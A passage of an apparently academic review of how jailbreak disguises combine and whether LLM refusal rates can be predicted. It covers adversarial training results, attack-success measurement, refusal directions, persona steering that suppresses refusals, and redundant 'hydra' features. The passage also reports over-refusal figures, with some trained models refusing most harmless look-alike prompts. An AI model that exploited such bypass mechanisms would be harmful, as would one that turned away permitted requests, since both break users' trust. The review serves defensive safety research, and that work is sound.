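Even a perfect description of a new attack would not predict how a model responds to it. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests with disguise A and 90% with disguise B. If the dictionary contains both disguises, it fully describes a new attack that combines them. That description would be the same whether the model refused the attack 95% of the time or 30% of the time.

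To predict the refusal rate, an evaluator would also need to know how each primitive affects refusals and have a rule for combining those effects. The evaluator could test such a rule by estimating the effects from attacks before the August 2024 cutoff, predicting the refusal rate for each later attack and comparing the predictions with measurements. The explainability score does not test this, because it compares attacks with each other and leaves out the model's responses.

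*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. When a detector was trained on the first month and then left unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels, with false alarms held at 0.1%, cut the share missed from 4% to 0.3%. Attacks therefore changed slowly enough for an updated detector to keep up, which fits the recombination hypothesis. But if the later attacks did consist mostly of old parts, training on those parts was not enough to keep the fixed detector's miss rate low.

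In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activations to compare streams of attack prompts with every known source of attacks, and raised an alarm only when no known source fitted. Their two detection methods recognised 45.8% and 64.8% of unseen sources as new. Many new attacks therefore produce activations unlike those of any single earlier attack, even though a dictionary might describe them well. But unusual activations don't necessarily lead to an unusual response.

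### Training on combinations or on single attacks

Dabas and colleagues also used the dictionary for defence. Their method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), trains a model on many combinations of primitives instead of on individual published attacks. After this training, two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, gave fewer harmful responses to attacks absent from the training data, including multi-turn attacks, and over-refusal stayed low. Covering more skills mattered more than adding data, and training on deeper combinations helped against more complex attacks. An open-weight model trained this way resisted most attack families better than OpenAI's o4-mini (2025), with a similar rate of over-refusal.

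These gains indirectly support the recombination hypothesis, since practice with old parts would help little against attacks made of entirely new ones. But the gains are averages over many attacks, so they do not show that anyone can predict the response to a particular combination. In a similar result outside safety, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reports that training on texts that combine one to three skills made models better at writing texts that combine four or five other skills.

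*MixAT* (2025) directly compares single and combined training. The researchers altered harmful training prompts in two ways, by changing the text and by changing the numbers that represent it inside the model. They tested each version of Zephyr-7B with several attacks and counted the requests for which at least one attack succeeded.

| Alterations used in training | At least one attack succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
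|---|---|---|
| No defensive training | 100% | 98.8% |
| Text only | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Numbers only | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Both, in separate examples | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Both, stacked in one example | 15.0% | 74.0% |

After the model was trained on text alterations alone, attacks of the kind used in training succeeded for only 2.5% of requests, but another kind succeeded for 57.5%. Most of the improvement came from training on both kinds of alteration. The further gain from stacking them, from 22.5% to 15.0%, is uncertain. All the success rates are multiples of 2.5%, which implies about 40 test requests, so this gain is a difference of only three requests.

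Stacking had a clearer benefit for over-refusal. The model answered 74.0% of harmless prompts after stacked training, compared with 47.2% after separate training. The benefit was much smaller for Llama-3-8B, which answered 40.0% after stacked training and 32.8% after separate training. It had answered 98.0% before either kind of training.

Over-refusal also depends on whether the training data include harmless prompts that look like attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta, on different mixes of plain and disguised prompts. Each disguised prompt combined two to seven tactics, and the harmless look-alikes used the same tactics.

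| Safety data in training | Unsafe responses, plain requests | Unsafe responses, disguised requests | Refusals of harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain prompts, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised prompts, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Disguised prompts, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

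Training on plain requests did little to make responses to disguised ones safer. Training on disguised requests helped more with plain ones, but the model still answered a fifth of them unsafely. A developer who looked only at disguised harmful requests would prefer the fourth mix, but it made the model refuse more than half of the harmless look-alikes. The 1.7% is probably optimistic because the disguised test prompts came from the same process as the training data. The model trained on all four kinds of data responded unsafely to 14.0% of a separate collection of disguised requests written by people.

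In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on disguises that another model had discovered by trial and error. The average harmfulness score fell by 43.2% across five families of attack that were not in the training data. After training on attacks from a single family, it fell by 28.6%. They attribute the difference to reusable primitives that the attacking model had discovered. They also consider a simpler explanation, that any sufficiently diverse set of attacks would work as well. A single family is also less diverse, so the single-family experiment cannot decide between the two explanations, although they present it as a way to do so.

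The defended model in *CHASE* refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Training on combinations is not always necessary. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the components of a model that pass information between words. When its only harmful training data were undisguised requests, the defence rejected 96.44% of attacks, compared with 96.58% after training on three families of harmful prompts. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, by contrast, a model trained on undisguised requests still answered most disguised ones. The defence, as well as the training data, evidently affects how far protection carries over from parts to combinations.

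How well training carries over to new attacks may also depend on their surface similarity to the training attacks. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested attacks meant to sway a model's choice among options, so its results concern manipulation rather than refusals. Training on four families of attack reduced the success rate of new attacks with a similar surface form from 33.4% to 3.4%. For two less similar families, the rate fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%.

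### Why the best success rate understates exposure

Papers on jailbreaks often report the success rate of the best variant of an attack. Different variants can succeed on different requests, so someone who tries several will get more requests answered than the best variant alone can. Suppose that an evaluator tests three disguises on the same ten harmful requests:

| Disguise | Requests the model answers | Success rate |
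|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 40% |
| C | 1, 8, 9 | 30% |
| At least one of the three | 1 to 9 | 90% |

The best disguise succeeds on 50% of the requests, but at least one of the three succeeds on 90%. The evaluator could not have calculated this union from the three success rates. If B and C had succeeded only where A did, the union would be 50%, and with less overlap it could have reached 100%. Assuming independence gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 79%. Calculating the actual union requires the results for each request, which papers that give one success rate per variant omit.

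*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) measured the gap on 100 harmful requests. It tested nine variants of one attack family and 36 of another on small open-weight models.

| Attack family and model | Average variant | Best variant | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| First family, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| First family, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
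| Second family, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Second family, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Second family, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The share of requests on which at least one of the 36 variants succeeded is 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share for the best single variant. For Llama-3.1-8B, at least one variant succeeded on 43 of the 100 requests, although the model seems fairly safe when judged by the best variant alone. *MixAT* reports a similar gap for one defended version of Zephyr-7B. No single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 70%.

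Part of such a gap can come from the number of attempts. An attack that succeeds with probability *p* on each try succeeds at least once in *K* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 tries.

They also sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its responses set high. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study of the same prompts had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies graded responses differently, and many of the prompts were not really harmful, but repetition alone evidently explains much of an attack's apparent strength.

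In the second family studied by Maple and colleagues, the union had 36 attempts per request and the best variant had one. An evaluator who wants to know how much of the gap comes from variants succeeding on different requests needs to give the best variant 36 attempts too. The union still measures a defender's real exposure, because an attacker can make 36 attempts.

Grading errors also accumulate across attempts. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of safe responses as successes, 36 independent attempts will produce at least one false success for about 30% of requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, collected 100 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 undisguised harmful requests. A search for refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request, while a model that graded the content counted one for only half. They recommend that comparisons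 of attacks use equal numbers of responses and validated graders.

Even counting every request that gets through under at least one disguise can understate exposure, because an attacker may also combine disguises in one prompt. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied this problem in image classifiers, limiting how much an adversary could alter each picture. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand both pixel noise and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 83.8% when the adversary could choose the more damaging kind of change for each picture, and 62.6% when the adversary could mix the two kinds, using less of each.

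Tramèr and Boneh also proved that mixing two kinds of noise does not help an adversary against a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose that the full allowance of one kind of noise can shift the total by at most *m*₁, and that of the other by at most *m*₂. An adversary who uses a share β of the allowance on the first kind and the rest on the second can shift the total by at most β*m*₁ + (1 − β)*m*₂. This is never more than the larger of *m*₁ and *m*₂, so a classifier that withstands each kind of noise separately also withstands the mixture. The argument fails for rotations, because their effect on the total is not proportional to their size.

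## How attributes combine inside the model

Tramèr and Boneh's proof works because a linear classifier adds up its inputs. If a language model's refusals depended on a similar sum, an evaluator could work out each attribute's contribution and add them. Researchers can investigate this in open-weight models, where they can record and change the numbers the model computes between request and response.

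### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

A direction in this space can correspond to a property such as harmfulness. Researchers usually estimate the direction by averaging the activations separately for two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless ones, and subtracting one average from the other. If *r* is a direction of length 1 and *h* is an activation, the projection *h*·*r* = Σ *h*ᵢ*r*ᵢ measures how far the activation lies along that direction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

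A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, much as Dabas and colleagues did with jailbreak skills. The entries are called features, and some match recognisable concepts such as violence. A feature is active when its weight is above zero. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

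### Three mechanisms and their predictions

Suppose that the log-odds of refusal are −4 for a neutral request, that attribute A alone adds 5 and that attribute B alone adds 3 (the numbers are invented). The model then refuses 73% of requests with A alone and 27% with B alone. Three mechanisms that fit these results make very different predictions for a request with both:

| Mechanism | Log-odds with both attributes | Refusal rate |
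|---|---|---|
| Linear read-out | −4 + 5 + 3 = 4 | 98% |
| Saturating read-out with a ceiling of 1.2 | min(4, 1.2) = 1.2 | 77% |
| Gate: A has no effect when B is present | −4 + 3 = −1 | 27% |

A linear read-out computes the log-odds as *c* + *w*·*h*, where *h* is the activation, *w* is a fixed list of weights and *c* is a constant. If A shifts the activation by *a* and B shifts it by *b*, the two together add *w*·*a* + *w*·*b* to the log-odds, which is the additive rule. This requires both a linear read-out and shifts that add. The shifts may not add if, for example, a photograph of a rooftop and a remark about falling together suggest something that neither suggests alone. Kernel models, which a later section covers, make a related kind of addition precise.

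With a saturating read-out, the log-odds stop rising at a ceiling, so the prediction is close to that of the maximum rule if the stronger attribute alone nearly reaches the ceiling. A gate produces an interaction by making one feature's effect depend on whether another is active. In the table, B closes the gate, but in other cases B might open it, and A alone would then have no effect. Single-attribute tests cannot reveal either kind of gate.

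### From one refusal direction to several

The leading account in 2024 was that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that removing this direction largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful instructions, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

This result concerns only the last step, so it does not show that attributes add. A model could compute its position along the refusal direction by adding attributes, taking their maximum or combining them with exclusive-or, and the intervention would work in each case.

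*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) provides more precise evidence about that last step. On 64 harmful prompts, disabling selected connections inside a model lowered the average log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −9.7. Restoring only the original position along the refusal direction raised it to 4.1, recovering 94.2% of the loss. The paper adds that this does not mean all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

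Later work found that the direction depends on the kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as human. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Cancelling the safety direction left 30% to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories in place, so one direction cannot account for all refusals.

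Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and at high strengths the models refused nearly everything. The directions differed more in how the models refused. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is not human, while safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues found a matching pattern in the features: many categories share a small core, while a long tail of other features is specific to a style or subject.

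These results suggest that different reasons for refusing feed into one decision about whether to refuse. They do not show how the reasons combine, because Joad and colleagues strengthened one direction at a time. Strengthening two directions at once, at moderate levels, could test whether their effects add.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also points to a shared decision. It compared refusals due to lack of knowledge with refusals due to safety and found a shared commitment to refuse, with features specific to each type emerging sharply only in the final layers. Over-refusal may be different. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), activations for harmful requests that a model refused had a consistent direction, but activations for harmless requests that it refused overlapped with those for requests it answered. A rule that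 predicts refusals of harmful combinations may therefore fail to predict over-refusal.

### Detecting harm and deciding to refuse

Models seem to represent harm separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found a separate direction for each. A model could still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak stopped it from refusing.

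*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether refusal features depend on harm features in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers compared the features that mattered for refusal across seven categories of harm. They treated the few that mattered in every category (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) as refusal features, and the category-specific ones as harm features.

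Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of features 100 times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Signals from different topics therefore appear to converge on a small set of refusal features. Either an additive or a saturating rule could hold at that point.

In one Gemma example, Yeo and colleagues found that presenting a harmful request as fiction sharply weakened the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features then had much less effect on the refusal features than it did without the fictional framing. The framing may act as a gate that reduces the harm features' influence. A simpler explanation is that the refusal features had little activity left to reduce.

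Language may also affect refusal after the model has detected harm. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model that represents harm along a direction shared across languages. The change in activations that accompanies refusal was nearly perpendicular to this direction, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10. This could explain why the model detects harm fairly evenly across languages but refuses unevenly.

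Giving a model access to tools appears to raise the level of apparent harm at which it refuses. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in two forms, as ordinary conversation and as tasks to carry out with software tools. They measured apparent harm as the projection on a harm direction and looked for the level at which a model refused half the time. This threshold was higher with tools in all eight models. Refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools for the third of requests with the lowest apparent harm, and the gap was smaller for the third with the highest.

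The refusal curves also differed in shape. With tools, refusals rose almost in a single step as the harm reading increased, while in conversation the curve was fairly flat. The flat curve may partly reflect a ceiling effect, because the models refused nearly everything in conversation. In five of the eight models, the conversational threshold was below the harm readings of all the harmful requests, so a constant shift in the threshold, as in the earlier example of a new system prompt, remains possible for those five.

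### A gate that depends on persona

The strongest evidence for a gate comes from *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026). Zhong and Li strengthened a direction for a compliant persona, meaning the model's own tendency to go along with requests. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Cancelling the persona direction in a later layer restored the rate to 96.8%, while cancelling a random direction had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the persona lowered the refusal rate from 69.0% to 31.9%, and cancelling it restored the rate to about its original level.

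The persona direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, so it did not simply cancel the refusal signal. Zhong and Li partly restored refusals by also adding the refusal direction in a late layer, but adding it in an early layer did not restore them. They conclude that the persona controls whether a refusal signal reaches the response, not whether the model computes one.

A linear read-out could still produce this result if it gave the persona direction a large negative weight and the refusal direction a positive one. The intervention was also more disruptive than an ordinary prompt. More than half of Llama's responses under the persona were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, and only 42% complied. The experiment shows that a persona signal can override a refusal signal, but not that a user claiming a profession would have the same effect.

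### Interactions between features

Prakash and colleagues looked for interactions directly, in the same two small models that Yeo and colleagues studied. They fitted a factorization machine, a statistical model with a term for every pair of inputs:

*ŷ* = *w*₀ + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ ⟨*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and *ŷ* is the predicted score. The first two terms are an additive rule, with a constant *w*₀ and a weight *w*ᵢ for each feature. The last term adds a contribution from each pair of features. If either feature is inactive, the product *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ is zero and the pair contributes nothing, so the term can represent a gate.

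The model computes the weight of a pair, ⟨*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩, from two short lists of numbers, one for each feature. It multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For the lists (1, 2) and (3, −1), the weight is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and estimating a separate weight for each would take a lot of data. With 20 numbers per feature, as in this study, the model needs only 20,000 numbers for all the pair terms.

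Prakash and colleagues compared this approach with a linear probe, which has no pair terms. They used each method to select features in Llama, then counted how many harmful prompts got a harmful response when those features were suppressed. Suppressing the probe's features produced harmful responses to only 101 of 861 prompts, significantly fewer than suppressing the factorization machine's features. The researchers conclude that the features interact in a "fundamentally non-linear manner".

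The comparison is weaker evidence than this suggests, because the two models differed in how their features were selected as well as in the pair terms. The researchers ranked the probe's features by weight, but ranked the factorization machine's features by similarity to features they already knew mattered. Their use of that prior knowledge could explain the difference in results. A fairer test would compare how well the two models predict refusals on new prompts.

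### Dormant features

The clearer evidence of interaction in the same study concerns redundancy. Before fitting the factorization machine, Prakash and colleagues had identified 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma that mattered for refusal. Yet 77 of Llama's and 1,656 of Gemma's were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When the researchers suppressed only the active features, the models refused many more of the prompts than when the inactive ones were suppressed too.

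Dormant features can take over when active ones are suppressed. In Llama, 74% of the redundant features became active after the researchers suppressed the active ones. Prakash and colleagues call these redundant features "hydra" features, after the monster that grows new heads.

Redundancy of this kind would make refusals less additive. If either of two features is enough to cause a refusal, having both adds little, and removing one may change nothing. The result would be close to the maximum rule. But the researchers silenced features artificially, and an ordinary change of wording may never activate the dormant ones. A test set could also miss them, which is a problem for the activation-based coverage measures described in a later section.

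### What the refusal signal depends on

Combinations should be easier to predict if refusal depends on a single harm signal than if it depends on many moral considerations. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) investigated what refusal depends on in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The main experiment used 42 matched pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral outcomes, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication. In an illustrative pair, one request is for help embezzling an employer's money and the other is for help handling it honestly.

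Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activation from one request in a pair to the other, then measured how far the model's internal signals for refusal and moral judgement moved. Copying more moral directions should move a signal further if the signal depends on them. The table gives each movement as a share of the movement from copying the full activation:

| Moral directions copied | Moral judgement | Refusal |
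|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

As Reblitz-Richardson copied more moral directions, the signal for moral judgement kept moving, but the refusal signal levelled off at about a quarter of its full shift. Copying a single harm direction produced 33% of the shift, which is within the study's margin for treating the two results as equal. OLMo-3's refusal signal therefore seems to depend on perceived harm, and hardly at all on the broader moral content the model uses for judgement. About three-quarters of what moved the refusal signal lay outside the moral directions.

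The refusal figure is roughly the judgement figure capped at 0.25, or min(0.25, judgement). This ceiling limits how much refusal depends on additional moral directions. Although the plateau resembles the saturating read-out described earlier, it does not show that refusal stops responding as a request becomes more harmful. A linear read-out of the harm direction alone would level off in the same way, so the experiment cannot distinguish addition from saturation.

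The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal plateau runs from 13% to 41%. A related measure of the gap between judgement and refusal is estimated at 21 percentage points, with an interval from −7 to 39, which includes zero. The outcomes were internal signals, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of requests with the most harmful intent, so a strong internal effect may make little difference to what this model does.

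In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusals seem to draw on broad moral content. Copying moral directions moved the model's refusal signal by 85% of the full amount and its judgement signal by 79%, while copying a single harm direction moved the refusal signal by 59%. Results for Qwen2.5-7B, tested on 19 pairs, were inconclusive. gpt-oss-20b appears to resemble OLMo-3, but the evidence is only a correlation.

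If these findings hold, an attribute that makes a request morally worse without making it look more harmful should affect refusals in Llama more than in OLMo-3. This prediction can help researchers choose which attributes to test. But Reblitz-Richardson did not vary two attributes together and measure the refusal rate for each combination, so the findings don't provide a rule for combining attributes or a refusal rate for any combination.

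It is even harder to predict a model's response from a single internal signal when the model reasons before answering. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted text arguing that a harmless request was harmful into gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, the model refused in all seven cases. Text arguing that a request was harmless turned six of ten refusals into answers. An attribute's effect on a reasoning model may depend on what the model writes about it before responding.

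### Text and images in the same model

Models that accept images could have separate mechanisms for refusing harmful text and harmful images. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched ten such models for "safety neurons", single units whose activity causes refusals. They found an average of 88 per model for text, less than 0.01% of all neurons, and between zero and nine for images. The text search also revealed redundancy, because only 38% to 78% of the text neurons turned up in the first round and the rest appeared after the researchers had silenced the earlier ones.

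Silencing the text neurons lowered refusals of directly harmful questions by an average of 43 percentage points, while silencing the image neurons changed them by about one. For harmful images with a neutral question, silencing the text neurons still lowered refusals by an average of 20 points, while silencing the image neurons had no consistent effect. Harmful images therefore seem to cause refusals partly through the mechanism for text. In some models, though, silencing the text neurons mainly removed stock refusal phrases rather than the refusal itself.

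Li and colleagues also measured refusals in a factorial design that crossed eight image conditions with three types of question, using 472 harmful aims. These are the rates for five of the models:

| Model | Harmless question, no image | Harmless question, harmful image | Harmful question, no image | Harmful question, blank image | Harmful question, harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.5% | 18.6% | 90.7% | 85.2% | 76.9% |
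| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.9% | 3.5% | 79.2% | 71.8% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.1% | 41.6% | 85.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 25.4% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 17.4% | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% |

The maximum rule predicts that the last column equals the refusal rate for a harmful question with no image. The prediction is within 5 points for seven of the ten models, mainly because they refuse close to 100% of harmful questions even without an image. It is off by 10 to 14 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Qwen3-VL-2B.

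The harmful image made Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuse harmless questions more often but harmful ones less often. No additive rule can fit that reversal on any scale. In about half the cases where the image turned a refusal into an answer, the model mentioned the image before complying. Li and colleagues suggest that the image changed how the model framed the request.

The increase for Qwen3-VL-2B has a different cause. A blank image raised its refusals of harmful questions as much as a harmful image did, so the model was reacting to the presence of an image rather than to its content. An evaluator who compared only harmful images with no image would have mistaken this for two harmful attributes reinforcing each other.

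## What learning theory predicts for unseen combinations

Another way to predict how a model will treat a combination is to start from its training data. Suppose that safety training included requests with attribute A and requests with attribute B, but none with both. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that when there are only two attributes, kernel models, a simple class of learners, must treat the missing combination by adding up one value for each attribute. This is a reason to expect the additive rule, at least in models that learn in a similar way.

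### The kernel theory

A kernel model turns each input *x* into a fixed list of numbers, and training adjusts only the weights that the model applies to that list. Its output can be rewritten as a sum over the training examples:

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

The kernel *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) measures how similar the new input *x* is to training example *i*, and the weight *a*ᵢ depends on the training data. The model's response to a new request therefore depends on how similar that request is to each training request.

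The theory covers inputs with a "compositionally structured" representation, meaning the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square, and less similar to a blue square. Likewise, a question about drugs in Hindi would be as similar to one about drugs in English as to one about gardening in Hindi. The assumption excludes prior knowledge that some values, such as "nurse" and "doctor", resemble each other. Lippl and Stachenfeld consider this the best case for compositional generalization.

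Their main theorem gives the output for any input:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *f*_J(*z*_J), summed over every *J* in Conj(*z*)

Here *z* is the list of attribute values in the request, *J* is a set of one or more attributes, and *z*_J is the request's values for those attributes. Conj(*z*) contains only the sets whose values occurred together in at least one training example. Each of these sets adds a number to the sum, and sets whose values never occurred together in training add nothing. A constant term also belongs in the sum.

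The proof groups the training examples by which values they share with the new request, and each group adds separately to the sum. If no training example has both A and B, the group for that pair is empty and adds zero.

With two attributes, the output on a combination from the training data is *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₁₂. Because *f*₁₂ can take any value, the model can fit any training labels, even an exclusive-or pattern. On an unseen combination, *f*₁₂ is zero, so the output is *f*₁ + *f*₂.

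With three attributes, pairs from the training data also count. Suppose that training included pharmacists asking about lethal doses in English, and requests in Hindi that involved neither pharmacists nor doses. When a pharmacist asks about lethal doses in Hindi, the output is

*f*(topic) + *f*(profession) + *f*(language) + *f*(topic, profession)

The model can therefore apply what it learned about pharmacists and doses to a new language.

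Many classifiers treat their output as the log-odds of a label. If a kernel model's output is the log-odds of refusal, the theorem implies that these log-odds follow the additive rule for two attributes that never occurred together in training.

### A safety example

Let +1 stand for refusing and −1 for complying, and suppose that training covers requests with neither attribute, with A alone and with B alone. If the model is purely additive and has no separate terms for pairs, its response to both attributes is

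*f*(AB) = *f*(A) + *f*(B) − *f*(neither)

The model refuses if the result is positive. In all three invented cases below, *f*(neither) is −1:

| A and B | *f*(A) | *f*(B) | *f*(AB) | Model's response | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two harmless parts that are harmful together | −1 | −1 | −1 | Comply | Refuse |
| A risky topic and a legitimating context | +1 | −1 | +1 | Refuse | Comply |
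| Two risky parts | +1 | +1 | +3 | Refuse | Refuse |

The model answers a request whose two parts are harmless alone but harmful together, and it refuses a legitimate request about a risky topic. Palaskar and colleagues found both kinds of mistake when models classified images with text. This match does not prove that those models add the effects of each attribute, because the maximum rule gives the same response as adding in every row.

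The training data also partly explain this error. If B were irrelevant, such as a remark about the weather, refusing in the second row would be correct. The three training labels are the same whether B is irrelevant or makes the request legitimate, so no learner could tell which is true from those labels alone.

An additive model can avoid both mistakes if its training includes other combinations of the same kind. Suppose training pairs some photographs of dangerous places with some remarks that hint at suicide. The model could learn a score that starts at −1.5 and rises by 1 for each of these two attributes, and refuse when the score is above zero. It would then comply when only one is present (−0.5) and refuse when both are (+0.5), even if that particular photograph and remark never occurred together in training. Similarly, a context that makes a request legitimate could lower the score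 for a risky topic.

No sum can fit an exclusive-or pattern, such as the earlier example of the paediatrician and the vet. A kernel model can memorise such a pattern for the pairs it was trained on but cannot extend it to new pairs.

### Memorization leak

Even when addition could give the right answer, a kernel model may not learn the right values. Lippl and Stachenfeld call one cause a "memorization leak". Gradient descent, the usual training method, favours small weights spread over many features, so the model stores part of what it learns in terms specific to the exact combinations in its training data. That part does not carry over to new combinations.

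They demonstrated the leak with a task in which each item has a hidden value from −4 to 4 and the model has to output the sum of two values. Training covered only pairs in which at least one item came from a chosen set, such as the item worth 0. When the values average zero both in the chosen set and overall, the prediction for a new pair is *m*(*v*₁ + *v*₂), with

*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*)

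Here *p* is the number of items in the chosen set, and *S* is the share of the representation that encodes each single component. If the representation encodes no pairs, *S* is 0.5, *m* is 1 and the predictions are exact. If *S* is 0.4 and only the item worth 0 is in the set, *m* is 0.67 and the model predicts 4.7 for 3 + 4. With three items in the set, *m* rises to 0.86.

If we apply the same equations to the safety example, with *S* at 0.4 and a similarity of zero between requests that share nothing, the three results change from −1, +1 and +3 to about −0.7, +0.5 and +1.6. The model's decisions stay the same, but its scores are closer to zero. Two risky attributes together raise the score from its baseline of −1 by 2.6 instead of 4. An evaluator whose single-attribute tests resemble the training examples would therefore overestimate the attributes' combined effect.

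### Shortcut bias

A model can also learn a rule that works on most of its training data but fails on combinations missing from that data. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied this "shortcut bias" with a context-dependence task, in which one component determines which of two others matters.

In an invented safety version, an operator's setting tells a model whether to judge requests by topic or by the user's age. Training includes every kind of request except adults' requests about risky topics.

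| Request | Judge by topic | Judge by age |
|---|---|---|
| Safe topic, adult | Answer | Answer |
| Safe topic, minor | Answer | Refuse |
| Risky topic, minor | Refuse | Refuse |
| Risky topic, adult (not in training) | Refuse | Answer |

A model could ignore the request and answer under the topic setting and refuse under the age setting. This shortcut gives the right response in four of the six training cells and the wrong one in both cells of the last row. A kernel model could learn the correct rule instead, because training pairs each setting with every topic and every age. Its representation and the training data determine which rule it learns.

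In the original task, each of the two features had six values, which made 36 combinations. The hardest version left nine combinations out of training, and the shortcut was right for two-thirds of the remaining data. Only kernel models that encoded pairs of components strongly enough generalized correctly. Leaving out only four combinations lowered the shortcut's accuracy to 9/16, and a much wider range of models then generalized correctly. On each version, a kernel model classified either all or none of the unseen combinations correctly, so adding a few combinations to training can switch such a model from getting all the remaining ones wrong to getting them all right.

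### Tests on deep networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks on these tasks using handwritten digits, and residual networks and Vision Transformers using small photographs. Each input combined several images, one for each component. Training used 20,000 to 40,000 examples.

On the addition task, the networks' predictions for new pairs were too close to zero, as the theory predicts. This error was generally smaller when the training set was larger and when the two images were farther apart, which makes a network encode them more separately. On the context task, the networks did better than chance when training left out one or four pairs but worse than chance when it left out nine, which suggests that they had learned the shortcut.

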